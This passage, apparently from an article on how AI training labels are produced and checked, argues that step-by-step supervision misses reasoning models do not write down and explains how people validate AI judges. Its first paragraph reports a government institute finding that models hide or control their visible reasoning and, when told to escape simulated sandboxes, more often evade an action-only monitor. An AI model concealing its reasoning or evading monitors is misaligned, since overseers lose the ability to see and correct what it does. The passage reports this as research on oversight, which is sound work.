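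Scoring steps also misses any reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told recent models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

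This weakens one of the arguments for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues considered it safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. That holds only if the written steps produced the answer. If a model can solve the problem without them, training on step scores may improve the explanation without changing the actual reasoning. A human or machine judge who reads every line would give the solution a high score whether or not the steps produced the answer.

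### What people still supply

People now write few of the labels in mathematics and programming, but they still decide what the labels should mean. They write the instructions for AI judges, the tests for code and the formal statements for proof checkers. In the zip tie experiment, they specified how accurate the detector had to be. One such decision can affect millions of machine labels, so it deserves more time than any single human comparison did.

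Teams that use a model as a judge also have to measure how often it agrees with people. At a minute per pair, two people can each compare the same 200 pairs of answers in under 7 hours of combined work. If they agree with each other 80% of the time and the model agrees with each of them about as often, it can probably take over most of the labelling. If it agrees with them only 65% of the time, the 15-point difference is too large to be chance. Reading the pairs where both people agree and the model differs will often show why. Teams need to repeat the test when the agent's behaviour changes.

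Between these tests, people can concentrate on cases where machines disagree. Suppose two different models judge 20,000 pairs and agree on 85% of them. People then judge the other 3,000, which takes 50 hours instead of 333. They should also judge a random hundred or so of the pairs on which the models agree, because two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

For work like the research proposals, people still have to supply most of the judgements. Each may take an expert an hour, so a few hundred would take as much time as tens of thousands of game comparisons.
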